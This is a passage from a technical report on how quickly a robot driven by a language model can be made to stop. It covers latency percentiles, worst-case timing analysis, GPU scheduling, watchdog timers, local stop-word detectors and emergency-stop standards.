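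The acceptable rate of late stops determines which percentile to measure. A developer who accepts one late stop in 10,000 needs the 99.99th percentile, so the p95 that most benchmarks report is of little use. Counting the halt orders that arrive after the deadline is simpler than estimating that percentile. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are late, a tester needs about 30,000 stops in a row with none late. An automated test that plays a recorded "stop" every ten seconds would take three and a half days. That is practical, but the result applies only to the network conditions, server load and conversation lengths during those days.

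## Can an upper limit be guaranteed?

To guarantee a limit, engineers have to prove an upper bound, a delay that the system can't exceed in any situation its designers allowed for. They have to prove it by analyzing the system, because nobody can test every possible run. Even if 30,000 test stops all happen on time, the next one could be delayed by ten seconds. The tests only show that such delays are rare under the test conditions.

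### How engineers prove a bound

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run on a given processor. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues describe how to find an upper bound for it in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*. An analysis tool examines the code without running it to work out which paths the program can take and how many times each loop can repeat. The tool then uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on the time for each step, and the slowest path gives the bound. For example, if a program reads at most eight sensors and each reading takes at most 5 microseconds, the readings take at most 40 microseconds.

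No tool can guarantee an upper limit on running time for every program. Such a tool would also solve the halting problem, and it is provably impossible to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Real-time programmers avoid this problem by giving every loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions.

The processor complicates the analysis too. An instruction can take far longer if it isn't in the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. But a tester can't always produce the slowest run by making every step slow. On one Motorola processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower, because the processor then fetched more instructions based on a wrong prediction, which pushed useful ones out of the cache.

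Where the tool lacks information, it has to assume the worst case, so a proven bound is usually higher than the true maximum. The longest measured time is usually lower than the true maximum, because tests cover only some of the possible runs. Wilhelm and colleagues report that most of industry relied on measurement anyway. Some developers add a margin, such as 20 per cent, to the longest measured time. *Overview on Static Timing Analysis*, from the Hamburg University of Technology, calls this "highly unsafe", because the tests may not have included the slowest case.

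### What prevents a proof for a language model

A language model writes tokens until it produces one that ends the answer. Nothing in the program limits how many tokens that takes, so real-time programmers avoid this kind of loop.

An upper limit is harder to guarantee for the hardware, because language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose makers keep much of the design secret. Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025), in *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block*, call timing guarantees for GPU software an open problem, mainly because of this secrecy. Their bound covers one small group of parallel computations running alone on a simulated chip. They also assume that memory requests never delay each other, which they consider unlikely in practice. That assumption would matter a great deal for a language model, because decoding time is mostly spent waiting for memory.

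Researchers have had to work out by experiment how NVIDIA's chips schedule work, and they can get it wrong. Bakita and Anderson, in *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, found flaws in three methods for running GPU tasks on time and traced the flaws largely to missing information about the chips. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) describes NVIDIA's usual priority mechanism as unreliable, so developers may not be able to count on it to run stop requests ahead of other work on the same GPU. Test results from one chip may not apply to another of the same model. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) reports that the layout of working parts varies from chip to chip and that NVIDIA doesn't disclose it.

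On a shared server, the delay also depends on other customers. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that once the expected workload exceeds the server's cache memory, no scheduling method can keep delays from growing without limit. A provider could refuse some requests to keep the rest on time, but a refused "stop" would get no answer. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) proposes a deadline for each token, based on an estimate of how long the request would take if it ran alone on the server. This could protect a robot from other customers' bursts of requests, but the limit is only as reliable as the estimate.

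Public networks don't promise a maximum delay either. Papers on wireless systems sometimes give a "worst-case" delay, but the term can mean something weaker than a maximum. *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* (2025) uses it for a delay that messages may exceed with a small, chosen probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the "worst case" is the 99.9th percentile.

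### Caps, fixed prompts and dedicated processors

A developer can remove some of these obstacles by running the model on the robot and restricting what it does. For example, a token cap limits the number of steps the decoding loop can run.

A cap on output tokens can cut the model off before it has answered. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes that an interrupted response may contain no final answer. If a model needs 300 tokens of reasoning and the cap is 200, the output ends on time but without a decision on whether the robot should halt. A model that gives its verdict in the first token avoids this problem, and its output can be capped at one token.

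A fixed prompt length similarly limits the work in prefill. In the worked example with an 8-billion-parameter model, a 4,000-token prompt and a 20-token cap gave a time of 0.8 seconds on the Jetson Thor. That is a minimum, because it assumes the chip works at full speed throughout. The cap and the prompt length limit how much the chip has to compute and fetch, but an upper bound also depends on the slowest speed at which it might do so.

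A dedicated processor removes the wait for other jobs and much of the interference from them. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, cite a case in which two tasks that shared a group of cores ran up to 100 times slower. Reserving part of a GPU is cheaper, but they found that one of NVIDIA's tools for doing so can assign two tasks to the same half of the chip. They built a tool that enforces the division, but only for cores, so tasks can still compete for memory unless the developer divides that too.

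Even a whole GPU can't guarantee an upper limit if an ordinary operating system has to start each job. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, timed five image-recognition models at NVIDIA, with 50,000 runs each. The program that started the runs had a CPU core to itself while other programs used the disk and memory heavily. One model, EfficientNet-B0, took a median of 0.83 milliseconds and a maximum of 98 milliseconds, almost 120 times as long, although the amount of computation was the same every time. They attribute the delay to a rare stall on the CPU side, where NVIDIA's software gives no timing guarantees.

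Keeping the whole loop on the GPU, so that the CPU only had to start it once, reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest run to less than a tenth of a millisecond for all five models. This requires a fixed memory layout, fixed clock speeds and a model that fits in the GPU's memory. A small stop-detecting model with a fixed prompt and a cap could probably meet these conditions, though a robot that gets hot would have to run the GPU at a clock speed it can always sustain. Inference time would then be much more predictable, but measurements alone would not prove an upper limit.

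Software can take deadlines into account without guaranteeing that they will be met. *EdgePace* (2026) describes a scheduler for small computers on which a language model shares memory with other tasks. The scheduler decides when to pause the model by estimating the remaining work from past response times, so an unusually slow job can still cause a missed deadline.

### What 300 runs prove

*Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) shows what can happen when a measured maximum is used as a deadline. The coach is a language model that monitors a simulated driver and can warn the driver or brake. It receives the car's speed, position and similar data as text, so the test involves no speech. Its answer is limited to 30 tokens and must begin with "NONE", "WARNING" or "ACTUATE", followed by a short instruction to the driver.

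Prahlad and colleagues ran three sizes of Llama 3 on a workstation with a powerful GPU and no network. They timed each model 300 times and used the longest time as that model's deadline.

| Model size (parameters) | Longest of 300 runs, used as the deadline (ms) | Distance at 10 metres per second (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 186 | 1.9 |
| 8 billion | 250 | 2.5 |
| 70 billion | 613 | 6.1 |

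In the stop-sign simulation, the car starts 100 metres from the sign at 10 metres per second, and the program calls the model every 100 milliseconds. If an answer misses the deadline, the program switches to a handler with hard-coded safety rules, such as emergency braking or pulling over. The car would stop from its starting speed in under six metres at the simulation's emergency braking rate.

Some answers missed the deadline, although Prahlad and colleagues call this relatively rare. They attribute the delays to the simulation program taking up computing time, calls coming in quick succession, and inference taking longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing. Conditions in use were therefore harder than those in the timing test. Some of the slow answers also came when the situation was changing, which is when a driver most needs the coach.

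Even under identical conditions, a call on the road could take longer than every call in the timing test. Slowing steadily from 10 metres per second to a stop over 100 metres takes 20 seconds, which is 200 calls at ten per second. The timing test had 300 calls. If all 500 come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the longest, so the chance that the longest occurs on the road is 200 ÷ 500, or 40 per cent.

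The same reasoning shows what a timing test can prove. Suppose that 1 per cent of all calls take longer than some time t. The longest of n test runs is below t only if every run is, which has a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. After 299 runs, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of later calls will exceed the longest one measured. In general,

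runs needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share of later calls allowed to exceed the maximum)

| Test runs | Share of later calls that may exceed the longest run, with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% |

The coach makes ten calls a second, so a one per cent miss rate would allow a miss every ten seconds on average. Taking ten measurements, as machine builders do for brakes, would prove almost nothing about a language model's upper limit.

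The calculation holds only if the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. It also gives no limit on how far past the deadline an answer can arrive. If a stall like the one in the NVIDIA test occurs once in 50,000 runs, a 300-run test has less than a 1 per cent chance of including one. Without seeing the stall, the developer would probably set a deadline of a few milliseconds, which the stall would exceed many times over.

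### A turn that never ends

A limit on each answer doesn't limit the whole turn, because a model can keep calling functions before it finishes. In the benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times. Each call was sensible in itself, but the model never wrote the closing reply that would have ended its turn.

How dangerous this would be depends on when the robot's software acts. If it carries out each call as it arrives, the robot halts at the first one, but if it waits for the turn to finish, the robot never halts. A benchmark that records a delay only when a turn ends would omit this turn.

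Bajrami and colleagues cap each turn at 20 function calls. This guarantees that the loop ends, but not soon enough for a halt. If each call takes 0.8 seconds, 20 calls take 16 seconds. None of the logged calls in the turns that reached the cap broke a safety rule.

Retries make the upper limit much longer. The benchmark's software could try a refused request up to ten times and wait up to a minute between attempts. The waits could therefore add up to nine minutes per request, or three hours for a turn with 20 requests. This is an extreme case, and the waits start out much shorter than a minute, but a limit this long is useless for stopping a robot.

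A deadline check can fail for the same reason if it is part of the program that calls the model. The driving coach's program detects a late answer by calling a function that compares the elapsed time with the deadline. A program that calls such a function only after the model has answered will never call it if no answer comes. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that robots need a watchdog independent of the model's loop.

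### A timer outside the model

A watchdog can pause a moving robot if the robot hears speech and the model hasn't decided by a deadline whether it means stop. This puts an upper limit on how long the robot keeps moving while it waits, even though the model may still take a minute to answer or never answer.

The timer can't simply start when someone begins to speak and wait for a verdict on the complete sentence. Any sentence longer than the deadline would then pause the robot. If it starts when the speaker finishes, someone who keeps shouting keeps postponing it. A better method is to check the latest sound at regular intervals while anyone is speaking and to require a verdict on each check. Then

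longest wait = time between checks + deadline + time to issue the pause

With a check every second, a deadline of 0.8 seconds and 10 milliseconds to issue the pause, the robot pauses at most 1.81 seconds after the word. The worst-case running times of the speech detector, the timer and the pause command still need to be bounded. Ordinary worst-case analysis can do this because all three can be short programs with fixed loops on a simple processor. The 1.81-second limit doesn't cover speech that the detector misses, for instance because a motor is louder than the person.

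The watchdog causes needless pauses. If the deadline is the model's 99th percentile, 1 per cent of checks end in a pause. At one check a second, that makes 36 pauses in an hour of continuous speech, nearly all of them for remarks that had nothing to do with stopping. If each pause lasts two seconds, the robot loses only 2 per cent of its time, but the frequent interruptions might well lead people to lengthen the deadline or switch the watchdog off.

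| Checks during speech | Share of verdicts that miss the deadline | Needless pauses per hour of speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One a second | 1% | 36 |
| One a second | 0.1% | 3.6 |
| Five a second | 1% | 180 |

More frequent checks shorten the longest wait but cause more pauses. A robot in a quiet room would pause at a much lower rate than any of these figures, because the watchdog runs only when someone speaks. If late verdicts come one after another, the robot would pause less often but for longer.

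A deadline set by percentile can also be too long to protect people. The invented System B, which is slow in 3 per cent of cases, has a 99th percentile of 6 seconds. With that deadline, a robot moving at half a metre per second could travel three metres before the watchdog acted. A deadline of half a second would prevent this but cause 108 pauses an hour at one check a second. The distance to people should determine the deadline, and the model is fast enough for the job if the resulting number of pauses is acceptable.

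Other designs for slow models replace a late answer with a simple action. *Mobile Embodied Agent Network (MEAN)* (2026) proposes a small model on the robot that supplies emergency actions when the cloud takes too long. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the software carries out an answer only if it is valid and on time, and otherwise uses a fallback. This can discard good answers that arrive late. When generation slowed in one test, the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 per cent.

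A robot that has paused can still use a late verdict on speech. If the verdict is "stop", the pause should become a lasting halt, and if it is "not a stop", the robot can carry on. The pause also has to be safe. A vehicle that stops in the middle of a fast road creates a new danger, as Baidu's taxis did in Wuhan.

### A radio stop with a 300-millisecond limit

Athena, a rescue robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a watchdog for its remote stop button (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, *Athena*, 2025). A handheld sender continuously transmits whether the robot may move, using three radio links at once. Two of the links send 20 messages a second and the third sends about nine. If nothing arrives on any of them for 300 milliseconds, a separate circuit board cuts power to the motors.

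After someone presses the button, every message carries the order to stop. Either a message gets through, or the robot receives nothing and the timer runs out. Athena travels 45 centimetres in 300 milliseconds at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second.

The full limit may be longer than 300 milliseconds, because a message sent just before the button press could arrive after it and restart the timer. On the slowest link, signals took up to 268 milliseconds to have an effect, so the power might stay on for almost 600 milliseconds if the links then failed.

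Fabian and colleagues switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five situations, including through a stone wall. The slowest result overall, 268 milliseconds, came from the test with only the slowest link switched on. They timed how long the power took to return because leftover voltage and the 300-millisecond timer would have distorted measurements of how long it took to go off. They argue that the on and off messages take equally long to transmit. A thousand runs suggest that at most about 0.3 per cent of later signals would be slower than the measured maximum, but the timer works however slow the radio becomes.

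Athena's design works because the messages contain the command. A cloud server's regular "still connected" messages would not work for a spoken stop, because they could keep arriving every 50 milliseconds while the request waits in a queue or the model repeats the same function call. The watchdog therefore has to wait for a verdict on the particular piece of speech. The software can number each check and accept only an answer with the same number, so that a late verdict on an earlier remark doesn't cancel the timer for a new one.

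A verdict can also arrive on time but be wrong. The 1-billion-parameter model had the shortest deadline in the driving-coach test, but it gave the wrong instructions and the simulated car failed to stop at the sign. A watchdog can't correct this mistake, because it only checks whether an answer has arrived.

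## How can a robot stop without waiting for the language model?

A local stop detector can act before the language model has started work, whereas a watchdog pauses the robot only after the model has missed a deadline. The detector is a small program on the robot that recognises a few stop words and sends the halt order directly to the motion controller. The language model receives the same sound, and the robot is already stopping by the time the model has interpreted what the person meant.

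The detector can be useful without catching every "stop". System B, the invented model from the section on worst cases, issued the halt order too late on 3 per cent of stops. If a detector catches nine in ten stop commands, and its misses are independent of B's slow answers, the share of late halts falls to 0.3 per cent. The detector helps only with words it is built to recognise, so after "whoa, not there" the robot still has to wait for B.

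### VoiceGuard

In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) tested such a detector on a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The arm moves towards the user's body, for instance to bring a cup to the mouth, and many of its intended users can't push it away.

The robot can stop without the network or the language model because a detector on a laptop listens continuously for "stop" and "pause" and passes them straight to the arm's control software. A second detector listens for the phrase "Hey Rudi" and then opens a connection to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the cloud, which turns the spoken request into a function call. Both detectors run on the laptop and use the open-source library openWakeWord. A rule-based program runs five checks on the function call, including whether the target is visible and whether an interruption is active, before the VLA model, SmolVLA, moves the arm.

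The speakers said "stop" 20 times while the arm was approaching its target, and it halted every time. The median time from the end of the word to the last joint movement was 210 milliseconds. That includes the time the arm took to slow down, so the halt order must have come earlier. With a cloud speech model on OpenAI's default setting, the 500-millisecond silence timer would still have been running at 210 milliseconds.

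Twenty successes are weak evidence of reliability, though, because at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate could still be up to about 14 per cent. Xiao and Cossovich do not report a p95 or the number of false alarms. They tested only the word "stop", spoken by members of the laboratory. A study with wheelchair users is under ethics review.

VoiceGuard also sends sound to the cloud only after the wake phrase, to keep nearby conversations private, so its two paths don't receive the same words. If someone says "not there" without first saying "Hey Rudi", the language model may never receive it. To catch indirect requests to stop, a developer would have to send all speech to a model while the arm is moving. A small model on the robot could do this and still keep nearby conversations private.

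### Shortcuts that still need a transcript

Systems that handle simple commands locally and send harder ones to the cloud are becoming more common. In their survey of speech recognition in robots, Li and colleagues write that these systems are often the most practical compromise. But a command that bypasses the language model can still go through other slow steps.

The 2025 robot arm that reserves the word "STOP" bypasses its language-model planner when it hears that word. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* reports an average of 1.41 seconds to process a spoken stop while the arm was moving. The planner averaged about seven seconds per step, so bypassing it helps. But the program still sends the sound to AssemblyAI, an online transcription service, and repeatedly checks whether the result is ready. This probably explains much of the gap between 1.41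 seconds and VoiceGuard's 0.21, although the paper doesn't define when its timing starts and ends. The recogniser got "Stop" right for all three participants, but each said it only once in that test.

In *Balancing Responsiveness, Reliability, and Flexibility in Natural-Language Robot Interaction*, Birr, Bärmann and colleagues describe a different shortcut for ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot in Karlsruhe. After transcription, the software compares the words with fixed patterns, such as "bring me the" followed by an object. If a pattern matches, the robot acts on it directly. Otherwise the words go to a language model. Trying the patterns first should take almost no time, so "whoa, not there", which matches no pattern, would reach the model only slightly later than if both ran at once. The paper doesn't give measured delays, so the robot's speed can't be compared with that of the two arms.

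ARMAR-7 responds to commands only in a state of "active attention", which begins when, for example, someone addresses the robot by name, and ends after a timeout or when the robot starts to speak. This rule keeps the robot from reacting to conversations between other people. But if it also applies to "stop", the robot may not respond to a bystander who shouts the word without the robot's name. Stop words should be exempt from any such rule.

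Any shortcut that bypasses the language model leaves it with no record of the command. If someone says "move one step forward" and then "a little further", the model can't interpret the second request without the first. In the Karlsruhe design, Birr and colleagues solve this by storing each command that matched a pattern and adding it to the model's prompt. A local stop detector needs a similar record. Without it, the model may continue the task and send the next movement to a robot that someone has just stopped.

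### Speed and accuracy in noise

Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, designed a detector for a drone's own microphone, which is next to the rotors and so picks up very loud noise. It recognises ten flight commands, including "stop", and its main versions have at most about 350,000 parameters. Every 100 milliseconds, the drone's computer analyses the latest second of sound. Each analysis takes 3 to 9 milliseconds, but the detector acts only when two in a row agree, so a decision takes about 200 milliseconds.

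Waiting for a second analysis reduces false alarms but delays the response. The review *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) describes a more general form of this trade-off, in which detectors that process more sound after the keyword are more accurate but respond later.

Lin and colleagues also measured how many commands the detector caught when they allowed it one false alarm per hour of rotor noise. The figures are for one of the detector's better versions and cover all ten commands.

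| Speech compared with rotor noise | Commands detected |
| --- | --- |
| 5 decibels louder | 91.1% |
| Equally loud | 85.5% |
| 10 decibels quieter | 59.7% |

The speech and drone noise were mixed on a computer, so nobody was shouting over a real drone. Most robots on the ground are much quieter than a drone, but their noise also changes as they move. When the rotors changed speed just before a command, versions that tracked the background noise lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy until they adjusted, which could take two seconds. A robot that suddenly speeds up could cause the same problem just as someone shouts "stop".

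Other sounds caused far more false alarms than the rotors. At a fixed threshold, one version reacted 42 times an hour to sounds such as alarms and footsteps, and 132 times an hour to nearby speech. Some of that speech contained real command words, and a detector for "stop" alone would react less often. Adding such sounds to the training data reduced the rates to 27 and 98 an hour. Lin and colleagues conclude that the drone needs a wake word. That makes sense for commands like "left" and "up", but someone in danger shouldn't have to say a wake word before "stop".

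A detector on the robot isn't always fast. In *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025), a small chip starts a new analysis every 500 milliseconds, and each takes about 370 milliseconds. If a word ends just after an analysis begins, the result can come about 870 milliseconds later. *Lumename* (2025) describes a wearable that alerts people with hearing loss to a keyword, on average 906 milliseconds after the word. Both delays are longer than VoiceGuard's whole stop, including the arm's movement.

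Accuracy figures depend heavily on who does the testing. openWakeWord's page on PyPI, a catalogue of Python software, suggests fewer than 0.5 false alarms per hour and fewer than 5 per cent misses as a reasonable standard. LiveKit, which offers a rival detector and so has an interest in the result, measured 8.5 false alarms per hour and 31 per cent misses for openWakeWord. At that miss rate, VoiceGuard's 20 halts in a row would have been extremely unlikely, so its detector evidently missed the word "stop" less often in the laboratory.

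Short words may also be harder to detect than phrases. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a general speech recogniser as a detector without training it for that task. It missed 4.5 per cent of the "Hey Snips" recordings, at about one false alarm every two hours, but 19 per cent of single short words. The two tests used different recordings and thresholds, so word length may explain only part of the difference. Detectors trained for the task do much better on short words in quiet recordings, where Lin and colleagues reached 98 per cent. Still, "stop" has only one syllable, so a developer who chooses a detector by its score on a longer wake phrase may find that it misses "stop" more often.

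### Shouting and unclear speech

People who need a robot to stop may be shouting from across the room. For *BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025), 98 actors recorded nonsense phrases at home, at different volumes and distances from a phone. One version of Whisper had a word error rate of 23 per cent for ordinary speech and 37 per cent for shouting. QuartzNet, a much smaller recogniser that would fit more easily on a robot, had error rates of 51 per cent for ordinary speech and 83 per cent for shouting. Whisper's error rate also rose from 22 per cent when the phone was next to the speaker to 45 per cent when it was outside the room.

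Nonsense phrases are difficult because the recogniser can't use neighbouring words to identify each word, so "stop" should be easier to recognise than these figures suggest. But developers who test a stop detector only with calm voices at close range will probably overestimate how well it works.

The difference can be even larger for people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech unclear. In *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a detector for ten Mandarin wake-up phrases. It missed none of the phrases from speakers without the disorder but 37 per cent from speakers with it. After Gao and colleagues adapted the detector with three minutes of recordings from each person, it missed 8 per cent. The test included only six speakers with dysarthria and two without, but the gap is very large. Cerebral palsy can cause dysarthria and also lead people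 to use a wheelchair, so people who use an arm like VoiceGuard's may have dysarthria. Setting up such an arm should include recording the user's voice to adapt the detector.

### Missed phrases and false triggers

A detector for "stop" misses "whoa", "not there" and "arrête". The developer can add more words, but each one makes false alarms more likely, and no list covers everything a frightened person might say. People may also avoid saying "stop". In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025), some participants felt uncomfortable interrupting a talking robot with "stop" because it seemed rude. They would probably care less about manners if an arm were about to hit them, but someone only slightly worried might well say "careful" first.

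Detecting any shout, whatever the word, would avoid depending on vocabulary or language. The recordings by Tuttösí and colleagues include labels for this purpose, but they didn't test a shout detector. A robot that stops at any shout might also pause very often in a home with children.

The same detector also responds wrongly to "don't stop", "the bus stop" and any "stop" on television. Laboratory tests can understate the problem. *Noise-Agnostic Multitask Whisper Training for Reducing False Alarm Errors in Call-for-Help Detection* (2025) reports that false alarms rose substantially when a call-for-help detector was moved into real settings.

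A small streaming recogniser could avoid some of these errors because it transcribes every word, so the software would receive "don't" before "stop". *Earlybird* (2026) describes one with 29 million parameters that gets words right about 80 milliseconds before the speaker finishes them. The test used recordings of people reading aloud, where earlier words help to predict the next one. A sudden "stop" has no earlier words, so recognising it may take longer.

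Another option is a filter that ignores speech meant for other people. The filter in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) decides in under 150 milliseconds and works without a network. But it missed 17 per cent of the speech addressed to the device, and its rate of false triggers rose from 2.1 to 7.8 per cent when a television was on. If the filter had to approve every stop, it could block about one in six genuine commands. It would be more useful after the robot has paused, to help decide whether it should resume.

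### Pause first, interpret afterwards

A robot doesn't have to be sure that it heard a real stop before it pauses. Let p be the probability that the person really wants it to stop, C the cost of a needless pause and H the cost of a missed stop. Pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × H. Pausing is therefore better when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a needless pause, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the robot should pause even if 99 out of 100 similar sounds turn out not to be stop commands. The following ratios are invented to show how much the threshold depends on the situation.

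| Situation | H compared with C | Pause if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm moving near a person's face | 99 times | 1% |
| Arm sorting rubbish with nobody close by | 4 times | 20% |
| Robot on a staircase, where a sudden halt could make it fall | Equal | 50% |

The detector's score measures how well the sound matches the word, but p also depends on how often people really tell the robot to stop, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that p is 0.7. Suppose people tell the robot to stop once every ten hours. With 0.5 false alarms per hour and 5 per cent misses, about 16 per cent of the detector's alarms are real, far above the 1 per cent threshold. With LiveKit's figures for openWakeWord, only 0.8 per cent are real, so under the rule the robot should carry on. A detector can therefore give so many false alarms that the robot shouldn't stop for them, even when a missed stop is 99 times as bad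 as an unnecessary one. The software can improve its estimate of p with other information, such as whether anyone is within reach of the arm.

H also depends on how long the language model takes to respond. A robot that carries on may do little harm if the model recognises the stop within 0.3 seconds, but it may hit someone if the model takes six seconds. The longer the model's slowest answers take, the lower the threshold for pausing should be.

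After the pause, as with a watchdog, the language model's answer determines whether the robot resumes or stays halted. If it resumes, it needs newly computed movements, because someone may have put a hand in its path during the pause. If the model doesn't answer, the robot should stay paused.

### When halting is dangerous

Pausing in time doesn't always prevent the harm, though the rule assumes it does. An arm that freezes while tilting a cup at someone's mouth keeps pouring. If the arm has pinned a person's hand against the table, freezing keeps the hand there. A two-legged robot can fall if it stops mid-step.

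In such cases, changing how the robot stops is better than raising the threshold. On the drone, Lin and colleagues translate spoken commands into target speeds, so "stop" can mean hovering instead of switching off the rotors. The humanoid in the Siemens work cell needed up to a second to come to a balanced halt, and a local detector can't shorten that time.

The planner has to choose in advance how the robot should stop, and update that choice as the task changes, because having the language model choose after the person has spoken would bring back the delay. While the arm is reaching for the cup, the prepared response could be to hold still. While it is pouring, the response could be to level the cup before stopping. When the person says stop, the detector triggers whichever response is current.

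### Does a spoken "stop" count as an emergency stop?

Under current standards, a person triggers the robot's emergency stop by hand, so the stop doesn't wait for the language model. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, defines the device that starts one as a "manually actuated control device". In the United States, ANSI B11.19 also requires a person to operate the device by hand, according to Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* The European Union's Machinery Directive requires clearly visible and quickly accessible controls, as a European Commission document explains, and a spoken command doesn't meet the visibility requirement.

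Even without the word "manually", a voice command would have difficulty meeting the other requirements of ISO 13850. The emergency stop has to work at all times, which rules out a microphone that the software mutes whenever the robot talks. The machine has to stay stopped until a person resets the device by hand, and the reset itself must not restart it. The arm that resumes when the user says "OKAY" breaks both rules. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, adds that the emergency stop function should reach at least performance level c, the third of five grades of reliability for safety controls. None of the detectors described here comes with evidence that it reaches that level.

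Under the standard, an emergency stop must not create additional hazards, and people should be able to press the button without first considering what will happen. Equipment such as magnetic clamps and brakes may have to keep running so that a robot can hold its load. According to iTeh's summary of the standard, designers can also choose a controlled stop, in which the motors stay powered until the machine stops moving. A humanoid may still collapse when the power goes off, unless it has sat down or something supports it.

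Voice can still be an extra way to stop a machine. *Researchers Develop Voice Control for Machining Equipment* suggests that a shout of "help!" could supplement the emergency-stop buttons, but not replace them. A research institute of the DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, has already tried to add a safety function to another unusual control. It developed a concept for an emergency stop on a tablet computer, even though ordinary tablets can't meet many of the requirements that safe remote controls meet.

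The physical button still has to work when the spoken stop fails. Motor noise doesn't affect it, and it works for people who can't speak or don't know the robot's language. Its circuit should stop the motors even if the computer running the detector has crashed. An arm like VoiceGuard's needs a button that a caregiver can reach and, where possible, a switch the user can operate with whatever movement they have. Someone across the room from a mobile robot can't reach a button on its body, so they would need a wireless one like Athena's as well as the spoken stop.
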